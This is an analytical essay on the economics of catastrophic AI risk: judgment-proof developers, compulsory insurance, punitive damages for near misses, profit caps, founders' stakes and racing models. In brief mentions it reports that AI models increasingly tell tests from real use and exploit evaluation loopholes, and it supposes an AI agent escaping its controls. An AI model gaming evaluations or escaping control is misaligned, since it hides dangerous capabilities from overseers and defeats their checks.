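A regulator could require a firm to hold more assets so that it has more to lose. With the numbers above, a firm that had to hold $62.5 billion would buy the precaution under strict liability. But a minimum asset requirement works mostly by keeping firms out, and it blocks good projects along with bad ones. Shavell's 1986 example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 ought to be allowed to run it, yet a rule requiring $2 million in assets might shut her out.

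In his 2005 article, Shavell shows that the best minimum level of cover is always lower than the possible harm. A firm just short of full cover already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it prevents very little harm and blocks some worthwhile projects. In his model, a minimum is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when no one takes care. That condition may fail for a technology with large average benefits, even if its worst case is dreadful. A minimum in the tens of billions would also leave frontier AI to a few giant companies.

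Courts can instead hold a parent company or a controlling shareholder liable, though *Bestfoods* restricted this. Shavell expects such liability to reduce risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. An AI start-up with a very rich backer may satisfy both conditions, while one with many passive investors satisfies neither.

Owners can respond by selling a hazard to someone with less to lose, and a rule that holds only the current owner responsible gives them a reason to do so. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies often transfer wells to one another. Low-earning wells are especially likely to be transferred, and to go to companies with lower revenue. Transferred wells produce similar amounts afterwards, but the new owners are less likely to seal them at the end of their lives. Sealing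 a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, which also puts the number of abandoned and unsealed wells in the United States at about 2.1 million.

Criminal penalties do not depend on a company's assets, and managers who would risk someone else's $10 billion may hesitate to risk prison. Shavell includes criminal penalties among his remedies but notes that they are costly for society to impose.

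### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can pay damages that a developer can't afford. But few of these judgment-proof firms will buy enough insurance by choice, because much of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's example, when a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A firm that cares only about average profit will buy no insurance, so the law has to require it.

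Suppose the $10 billion firm must insure against the whole $100 billion harm. If the probabilities are annual, a fair premium is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $0.2 billion with it. Spending $0.5 billion on the precaution now saves the firm $0.8 billion in premiums, so it takes the precaution. It also pays for the expected harm in advance, so it has no reason to launch a product that does more harm than good on average. Liability alone could not produce this outcome. The firm's attitude to catastrophe hardly matters, because it pays the premium whether or not a catastrophe happens.

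The best evidence that such a rule can work comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses administrative data on oil and gas producers to study a 2001 rule requiring them to insure against environmental damage costing more than their assets. Insurers set premiums according to a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for such damage. Small producers had been the most able to avoid paying for damage by going bankrupt, so their behavior had the most room to change.

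The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that the small producers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably after the law took effect, while the large producers' violations hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from better practices, but many small producers also cut output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, though some high-cost production that may not have been worth its social cost disappeared. The requirement therefore seems to have changed both how carefully companies drilled and which companies drilled, whereas Akey and Appel found an effect only on care.

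The Texas insurers had an advantage that an AI insurer would lack. Oil wells have leaked for a long time, and a driller's record says something about its next well. An insurer that cannot observe care must charge a careful developer and a careless one the same premium. Full insurance then makes things worse, because the developer has nothing left to lose. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If better training for its workers would not lower the premium, the insured utility may skip it. Without the policy, it would at least have worried about its own $200 million. (He adds that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would blunt deterrence.)

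Insurers can check physical equipment more easily than conduct. They could verify that a laboratory has installed an air filter, but would find it much harder to tell whether the staff take warnings seriously. Testing the product may not help enough either. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An insurer who relied on such tests could misprice the risk that the policy is meant to control.

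A developer may also be unable to afford the premium. A start-up with $0.5 billion in the bank cannot pay a $1 billion premium, even if its product would eventually be worth $5 billion to society. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best insurance requirement is therefore often below the full harm, but lower cover weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. In the running example, the firm buys the precaution only if its policy covers a little over $50 billion. A legislature under pressure from industry could easily set a requirement too low to change the firm's decision. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared the bonds that 13 American states demand from oil and gas companies with the average cost of sealing an orphaned well, and found that the bonds were too small in 11 of the states.

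Correcting the developer's incentives is even harder when the harm exceeds the insurer's own resources. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion sells the firm a policy for $100 billion. If the disaster happens, the insurer goes bankrupt too. At a 1% chance of disaster, it expects to pay out 1% of $20 billion, so competition pushes the premium down to about $0.2 billion, and the precaution would save the firm only $0.16 billion. The insurer is now judgment-proof, as the developer was without insurance. If a catastrophe would leave no courts and no claimants, the insurer expects to pay nothing and has no reason to charge for the risk, however large the policy.

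### Punitive damages for near misses

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court might charge the developer for the risk earlier, after a smaller accident. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes this for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a developer causes harm it can pay for, and the incident shows that it also risked harm no one could pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

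Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of a lesser accident with the same cause, such as an AI agent that escapes its controls but does little damage. After the lesser accident, while the developer is still solvent and the courts are still open, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages to the award. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

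The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If the lesser accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion, and the $10 billion firm would again be unable to pay. The lesser accident and the catastrophe must also have the same cause. A developer that learned to prevent small failures without reducing the underlying danger would avoid the damages even though the risk of catastrophe remained. The scheme would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses.

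Judges and juries would need to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, on which experts disagree widely. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will survive constitutional review, but in this example an accident that did $100 million of damage would need an award a hundred times as large. Still, the proposal is the only one here that makes a developer pay for harms that would leave no one to sue, and even a rough charge may be better than none.

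### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry whose worst accidents cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, a plant's operator is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims do not have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In exchange, its liability is usually capped.

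Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute a little over $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Since every owner helps pay for such an accident at someone else's plant, each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar pool among the leading AI developers would give them a financial reason to monitor one another, and they are probably better than an outside insurer at recognising carelessness.

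This system makes it easier for victims to trace the responsible party and guarantees them some money, but it does much less to make an operator bear the full risk. The law caps the operator's liability, and losses above that ceiling fall on the victims unless the government pays. In the American pool, an operator that has just had an accident owes the same contribution per reactor as one with a spotless record. If the system works, it is partly because a safety regulator licenses and inspects every plant.

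Even when the law sets no limit on liability, a company may bear only part of the harm it causes. Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, yet Tokyo Electric Power could not pay for the 2011 Fukushima accident by itself. A public body advanced the money for compensation, and the state took control of the company. The government could hardly have let the victims go unpaid, but a developer that expects such a rescue has even less reason to buy insurance.

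### AI liability and insurance in 2026

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive makes the producers of software, including AI systems, strictly liable for harm from defects. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove. However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or the cost of a disaster to businesses and public services. It also does not require developers to carry insurance. The European Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

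American claims rest largely on state tort law, which judges are still adapting. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Such cases involve identifiable victims and sums that a company can pay, so they may make developers take more of the ordinary harm they cause into account, but they do little about harms greater than the company could pay for.

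Some insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Such caution is understandable because, as Bengio and colleagues emphasise, evidence on the risks of AI is slow to emerge and hard to assess. But if insurers would not sell the cover, requiring developers to buy it would achieve little and might in effect ban smaller developers.

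### Liability or regulation?

Shavell compared liability with direct safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when the developer knows more about the risk than the authorities do, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after an accident. Safety rules work better when the developer could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. For a powerful new technology, there are arguments for each approach, because the developer knows much more than the regulator but the worst harm would bankrupt the developer.

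Safety rules can work regardless of the developer's wealth, because the developer must comply before it can operate. In the running example, a regulator could require the $0.5 billion precaution, but it would have to know that the precaution exists and works. A developer that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may go ahead with a project that isn't worth the risk. Shavell thought in 1986 that each remedy was imperfect and that a combination would probably be best.

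Koh and Sanguanmoo raise an objection to liability that would apply even if courts were flawless and developers had unlimited money. A rule that depends on whether a technology proves dangerous can operate only if the developer takes the technology far enough for everyone to find out, but the reason to regulate is to control how far it goes while nobody knows. In their comparison of regulatory timing, a rule based on whether the technology is actually dangerous would give the best result, but they class it as infeasible. They prefer rules based on what the regulator learns along the way.

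The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm before it occurs, but it works much better for cars than for a technology that appears harmless until it has spread too far to withdraw. A car maker tests its brakes because it expects to pay for crashes, which are frequent and small relative to the company, and it can recall a faulty model. The developer of a technology that seems harmless at first faces no claims until the damage appears, and by then a court can award damages but cannot reverse its spread. An ongoing charge, such as a tax, would at least not have to wait for the damage.

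## How do concentrated gains make a developer bolder?

A developer that would gain far more from success than everyone else could take too much risk even if the law made it bear all the harm it caused. For example, if a laboratory accident starts a pandemic, the laboratory's owners may fall ill like anyone else, but if the research produces a cure, patients recover and the owners also get rich. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such developers disproportionate winners. In their model, the developer and society suffer equally if the technology is dangerous, but the developer values success β times as much as society does, where β is greater than 1.

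### Ten times the gain

In the worked example, where society has γ = 2, multiplying the developer's utility in the safe state by β moves its preferred level to

l = ½ · ln(βμ/(1−μ)).

At μ = 0.9 and β = 10, the level rises from about 1.10 to about 2.25. A developer that gains no more than society but counts only a tenth of the harm stops at exactly the same level and is just as willing to start work on a technology that is probably dangerous.

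The match is no coincidence. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number leaves her choices unchanged. If a developer gives gains a weight of β and losses a weight of α, we can divide both weights by α, and it will choose as if it gave gains a weight of β/α and losses a weight of 1. Only the ratio matters, and the general formula is

l = ½ · ln((β/α) · μ/(1−μ)).

Two modest distortions can therefore combine into a large one. Society breaks even, compared with having no technology, when the ratio is nine. A developer that counted only a third of the harm would still leave society better off, and so would one that valued success three times as much as society does. A developer that did both would reach the break-even ratio of nine, because the two factors of three multiply.

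### Why the remedy depends on the cause

The ratio determines where the developer stops, but not how much it has at stake. The table compares the two developers under four rules. The number in brackets is the project's value to the developer, in units of society's utility.

| Rule | Counts a tenth of the harm (α = 0.1, β = 1) | Values success ten times as much (α = 1, β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.25 (0.72) | 2.25 (7.20) |
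| Liability for all harm | 1.10 (0.40) | 2.25 (7.20) |
| 90% charge on gains | 1.10 (0.04) | 1.10 (0.40) |
| State takes half the gains and bears half the losses | 2.25 (0.36) | 2.25 (3.60) |

Liability corrects the incentives of a developer that ignores harm, but not those of a developer with outsized gains, which already bears its full loss. To restrain the developer with outsized gains, a court would have to charge it ten times the harm, which few companies could pay. A 90% charge on gains restrains both, but it leaves the developer that ignores harm with a tenth of what the project is worth to society. Even a small start-up cost would then deter it from a worthwhile project.

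If the state takes the same percentage of gains and losses, the developer's two weights shrink by the same proportion and its choice stays the same. A profits tax would work like this if the state refunded that percentage of every loss. Real taxes usually let companies deduct losses from later profits instead, but a company that fails has no later profits. To the extent that losses can't be deducted, the tax falls only on gains and makes the developer a little more cautious. A 25% tax with no refunds would cut β from 10 to 7.5 and the preferred level from 2.25 to 2.11.

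A regulator should also expect more lobbying from the developer with β = 10, because it has a larger stake. With no rule in place, that developer would pay up to ten times as much as the other for permission to go ahead.

### Stock options

A company's managers make its decisions, and they can earn money differently from its shareholders. A stock option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today. Suppose that price is $100, the same as the current share price, and the company can take a gamble with a 40% chance of raising the share price to $150 and a 60% chance of lowering it to $50. Shareholders lose $10 per share on average. The option pays $50 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, so a manager who holds the option gains $20 on average, compared with nothing if the share price stays the same.

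Options can also make a manager more cautious. If she has the right to buy at $20, her option is worth $80 when the share price is $100 and $30 when it is $50, so she would lose more than 60% of its value if the share price halved. If most of her wealth is in such options, she may well avoid a gamble that carries this risk. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) tested this in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* by studying companies whose workers had already handled a chemical when scientists identified it as a carcinogen. The discovery suddenly raised the chance of expensive lawsuits. The researchers estimated that a typical potential liability was about 5% of a company's assets, and that a shock of that size would multiply the median probability of financial distress by 30. They then compared chief executives by the pay they already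 held, which their boards had set before anyone knew of the danger. They followed each company for three years and left out the years after a change of chief executive.

The key measure was vega, the amount by which a manager's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. After the discovery, the variance of share returns rose at the exposed companies, and the increase was 50% larger when the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with a high vega also did less to protect their companies from the new danger. They cut debt less, built up less cash and were less likely to buy companies in other lines of business.

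This is good evidence that option-like pay affects risk-taking, but managers who like risk may choose jobs that pay in options. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between managers and for their age and tenure, which only partly rules out that explanation. They also measured risk to shareholders, and a company can endanger the public without making its share price more volatile. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* reviews studies with conflicting results on whether options increase risk-taking. In one, by Armstrong and Vashishtha, options led managers to take more market-wide risk but not more of the risk specific to their own company, which is mostly the kind a dangerous product creates.

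Boards made new awards less option-like as soon as the danger was known, but the total holdings of sitting chief executives took three to five years to change significantly. A regulator who restricted only new awards would have to wait just as long.

### Founders and investors

The founders of AI companies hold far larger stakes than most executives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), its seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or roughly $20 billion each.

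Their β need not be enormous. A person with $20 billion can buy little more with the next $20 billion, and a founder whose whole fortune is in one company has good reason to fear its collapse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge removes most of the personal gain, but it could also make a founder bolder. More money can still do good through a large charitable fund long after the donor has run out of things to buy, so a founder who cares about those causes may still value the last billion highly.

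Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is much closer to a set of options. His salary was $54,080 in 2025. Fortune (2026) describes a share award in 15 blocks, each of which vests only if the company reaches a preset market value. The highest target is $7.5 trillion, more than four times the company's value when it went public in June 2026, and he must also establish a colony on Mars. A second award depends on building data centres in space. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) values the two awards at about $760 billion if he meets the top targets. If the company failed, the shares he already owns would lose some of their value, but the awards increase his gains from success without adding to his losses from failure. He also controls 85% of the votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary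 manifesto*, so other shareholders could hardly stop him from taking a bad gamble.

Outside investors may push a company towards risk for a different reason. A venture fund with stakes in twenty start-ups can still profit if nineteen fail and the last returns a hundred times the fund's investment in it. The fund would therefore prefer each company to aim for a huge success, even when its employees, who have only one job, would rather be cautious.

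A very broad portfolio can reverse this. Suppose an index fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a launch would either add $500 billion to the developer's value or destroy $1 trillion of value at other companies. The fund would gain $5 billion or lose $10 billion, so it has a reason to care about harm the developer does to other companies. It would still overlook harm to people and things outside the stock market. One estimate in Khaleej Times is that by the end of 2026, index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

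Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and they also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Amazon and Google gain from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers, so they may want it to grow faster than an ordinary shareholder would.

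### Who decides at Anthropic

One way to keep β from affecting decisions would be to give control to people who don't share in the profits. Anthropic's prospectus describes a partial version of this. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The company warns investors in the filing that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

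The founders, however, hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The special share carries no claim on profits, but the people who control it own ordinary shares worth billions of dollars. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a transition begins that eventually cancels the special share. Until then, the trust's independence matters only as long as the founders and employees accept its decisions.

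The same filing warns that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Anthropic's owners could therefore have both a β above 1 and an α below 1, and the two effects would multiply. None of these documents gives a value for either number.

### Profit caps and what happened to OpenAI's

In the worked example, a profit cap works well. Suppose the developer with β = 10 may keep its gains only up to the amount it would earn at level 1.10. It then stops at that level, because going further would increase its losses if the technology is dangerous without increasing its gains if it is safe. The cap removes the part of the reward that leads the developer to overshoot but leaves most of the rest, so the project is still worth 5.8 units to the developer, compared with 7.2 under no rule and 0.4 under the 90% charge.

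In practice, profit is a poor measure of danger, because a company can make a fortune from a harmless product or lose money on a dangerous one. The right cap also depends on how likely the technology is to be safe, so a regulator would have to raise the cap as evidence of safety came in.

OpenAI adopted the best-known cap on investors' returns in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm under its nonprofit parent. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $1 billion could take out $100 billion before the cap had any effect, which left plenty of reason to take risks. The cap also gave the nonprofit, which controlled the company, a claim much like a stock option, since it paid out only after a spectacular success. The cap itself gave the nonprofit's board no reason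 to be careful, though the board may have cared more about its duty to the mission than about the money.

OpenAI removed the cap in the restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company but holds ordinary equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in value. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft received about 27%.

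The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's valuation reaches a milestone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its equity at about $140 billion and its share rights at about $27 billion at the end of 2025. So about a sixth of its holdings still pay off like an option. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* includes Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with more than half of the company. A larger stake would have spread the gains more widely, but it would not by itself have made the Foundation more cautious.

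Sam Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company. If he is still eager to push ahead, his β must come from something other than shares, such as influence or a place in history, and a cap on profits would not affect it.

### The Windfall Clause and public stakes

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any profits that exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, and argues that American company law allows this. The main aim is to share the benefits of AI widely, but the clause would also lower β when profits are extremely large. If it took half of the gains of a developer with β = 10, the developer's preferred level would fall from 2.25 to 1.90. Lowering it to 1.10 would require taking 90%.

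Because of the threshold, accepting the clause costs a company little, but the threshold also limits the clause's effect on risk, since a company could take many dangerous steps before reaching it. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its profits exceeded $1 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

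OpenAI's experience is also discouraging. A company gives up little by promising away a windfall that seems remote, but the promise becomes expensive once the windfall looks likely, and by then the company has investors who want it changed. Such a promise would be more credible if an outside party with no reason to renegotiate could enforce it.

A government could instead take a stake in the developer. Ordinary shares would give it the same percentage of the gains and the losses, so on their own they would change the developer's choice no more than the proportional tax did. But if the stake doubled the value that society gets from success, society's preferred level would rise from 1.10 to 1.45, closer to the developer's. The government would also be investing in a company that it regulates, and a finance ministry that counts on the dividends may not welcome a safety agency that wants to stop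 the work. To make the developer safer, a public stake would need voting rights or a board seat, and some distance from the regulator.

### Pay that the company can take back

Managers can profit even from a dangerous technology if they sell their shares before anyone discovers the harm. Suppose a launch lifts the share price from $100 to $150, and two years later the product proves harmful and the price falls to $20. A manager who sold after a year makes $50 a share whether the product is safe or not, so she has no financial reason to find out. If she had to hold her shares for five years, she would lose $80 a share when the product proved harmful.

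Under Anthropic's listing rules, the co-founders and the largest holders must wait up to 365 days to sell their shares, and most other holders up to 180, though employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day. These waiting periods are mainly meant to keep a wave of sales from depressing the share price. A waiting period designed for safety would have to last as long as the harm might take to appear, which could be many years for a new AI system or an engineered organism.

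A company can also recover pay it has already handed out. This helps when a manager has sold her shares early or received a cash bonus, but the company can't take back more than it paid, so her losses are limited, much like those of a company that can go bankrupt. Paying her partly in the company's bonds would give her less to gain from an extraordinary success, since a bond pays a fixed amount however well the company does. No form of pay can help with the worst case because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would do equally badly if AI killed everyone.

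### Would smaller rewards mean less innovation?

One objection to limiting rewards is that large rewards pay for useful research. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a drug with a one in ten chance of working. To break even on average, it must earn at least $10 billion if the drug works. A $5 billion cap on that reward would end the project, even if the drug would be worth $100 billion to patients. Many innovators already capture little of the benefit they create, so cutting their rewards would further weaken an incentive that is already too weak.

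The carcinogen study gives the objection some support. Chief executives with less option-like pay made larger cuts to research and development after the danger emerged. Boards often grant options because managers with a lot to lose may turn down good projects. A rule that made pay less option-like could bring that problem back.

However, a developer decides whether to start a project based on its total expected reward, and how far to go based on the reward for the next step. A regulator can reduce the reward for the next step without reducing the total by much. The capped developer, for example, kept about four-fifths of its project's value. In the drug example, a cap of $20 billion would leave the project well worth starting. The government could also pay part of the cost upfront. With a $0.5 billion grant, the laboratory would need only $5 billion from success.

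OpenAI's history suggests that a high cap deters some investment but not all of it. The company raised billions of dollars while the cap was in force, but SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure. Whether losing that $10 billion would have harmed society depends on how OpenAI would have spent it. The objection holds if the money would have paid for useful products, but the cap was meant to discourage investment that would have sped up the development of technology nobody yet knows to be safe.

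## How does a race make cautious developers take more risk?

A developer can push a technology further than society would like because a bolder rival is working on the same thing. This can happen even if the developer bears the full harm of its technology and gains no more from success than society does. Stopping alone would not protect it from a disaster the rival causes, so it would only miss the gains if the technology turns out to be safe.

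### A shared disaster and private gains

Koh and Sanguanmoo model this race with several developers that learn the same things about the technology at the same time. If the technology is dangerous, they all suffer the harm caused by whichever of them went furthest. If it is safe, each gains according to its own level, multiplied by its own factor β. Each developer sees at once whether its rivals have stopped and can respond immediately. In equilibrium, they all stop at the level that the developer with the largest β would choose if it were alone.

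When one developer stops and another continues, the one that stopped will suffer the leader's disaster if the technology is dangerous, whether or not it catches up. If the technology is safe, the developer that stopped gains more by catching up. Catching up may therefore help it and can't hurt it, so no developer stays behind.

The developer with the largest β then decides where they all stop. As long as it wants to continue, its rivals cannot stop it, and its own payoff is the same whether or not they follow. Once it wants to stop, the others do too, since they have less to gain. If one of them continued anyway, the rest would follow, and it would have taken a gamble it did not think worthwhile.

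In the running example, where society has γ = 2 and the technology is 90% likely to be safe, suppose three developers have β = 10, 3 and 1. Alone, they would stop at levels of 2.25, 1.65 and 1.10 respectively, but in a race all three go to 2.25. The third developer has the same preferences as society, and the table shows what that developer expects to gain or lose, in units of society's utility.

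| What the developers do | Payoff to the developer with β = 1 |
|---|---|
| All three stop at 1.10 | 0.40 |
| All three go to 2.25 | −0.04 |
| It stops at 1.10 and the others go to 2.25 | −0.25 |
| It never starts and the others go to 2.25 | −0.85 |

The cautious developer would rather nobody had the technology than have everybody go to 2.25. It still goes to 2.25, because its rivals will be there and anything else it could do on its own would be worse. Someone who saw only this choice would think the developer was bold.

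Koh and Sanguanmoo prove the result for any way of learning and under any tax or limit, so a regulator can treat the whole industry as one developer with the largest β. The race makes the other developers take as much risk as the boldest one, but it does not make the boldest one take more. If all three had β = 1, they would stop at 1.10, where society would, and so would a hundred such developers. This reassuring result assumes that no developer's success comes at another's expense, which is true of few commercial races.

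### Racing for a single prize

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, meaning how much each minds losing.

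Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing relative to a disaster. The rival holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader goes no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, if each team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster (e = 1), the chance is 80%. If the teams are evenly matched (Δ = 0), they take no precautions.

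Neither team in this model wants risk for its own sake, and the leader would choose full safety if it had no competitor. Adding teams increases the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Giving teams more information about one another's capabilities also increases the danger, though this result changes when rivals can respond to what they learn.

### What makes three laboratories hurry

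Gan numerically models a similar contest during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capabilities research. They devote 5% to safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Each laboratory's total computing power doubles every six months.

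A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, half of the industry's value goes to the commercial leader, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win that position. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three arrive together.

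Slower research reduces risk by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also adds risk by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, measured as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A value of 1% means that a month's delay raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its previous level.

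A racing laboratory that considers one more month of delay weighs three things:

- Its payoff arrives a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, this costs it 0.25%.
- Its rivals gain ground in the contest, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff.
- Only its own research slows down, so the hazard to the industry falls by just a third of the value of a month.

The delay therefore costs 2.75% and brings a third of the benefit, so the laboratory accepts it only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, this minimum is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r the discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ (kappa) the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three laboratories, none falls behind and the delay brings the full reduction in hazard, so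 the minimum is r, or 0.25%.

The table shows where the laboratories stop slowing down under each arrangement. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Arrangement | Hurdle for one more month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each laboratory counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
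| Race in which speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making the laboratories count all the hazard they add. If they still ignore two-thirds of the hazard, removing the contest lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If they already count all of it, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the same gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

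The order matters because the effects of racing and of ignoring part of the harm multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm acts as if every reason to hurry were three times as strong, and the race is by far the strongest of those reasons. The same multiplication occurs when a single developer ignores part of the harm and also has outsized gains.

### How far to trust the numbers

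Gan's inputs describe an illustrative scenario. He takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then works out how sensitive the contest would have to be for that to be their best choice. The model therefore can't show that laboratories are racing this hard.

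The common rule is not a social optimum either, because it maximises only the combined payoff of the three laboratories. Including customers' benefits from better AI would favour going faster, while including everyone else's losses in a catastrophe would favour going slower. The rule's research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and most of the remaining progress comes from the growth of computing power. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, even the best version would leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

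The contest matters less when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is lower. If that probability is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the ignored hazard accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan's calibration fails if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the ignored hazard would then be enough to push the laboratories past the assumed 50% without any effect from the contest. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5% and 10%. He argues that the right number for his model should be higher, since it assumes a takeoff at full speed, but a reader who accepts the surveys would have reason to doubt the effect he attributes to the contest.

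The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50% the laboratories' best choice. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so rushing through it avoids more exposure. If κ stays at its original value, the laboratories still race, putting 95% of their computing power into research, the most that the model allows.

Delay helps only if safety research advances in the meantime. Otherwise, it would only prolong exposure to the risk, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

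### More competitors

In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% when two laboratories race, 75% with three and 81% with four. With more rivals, each laboratory takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more competitors to take the prize from. He assumes that every new laboratory brings its own computing power and that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which go up to five laboratories.

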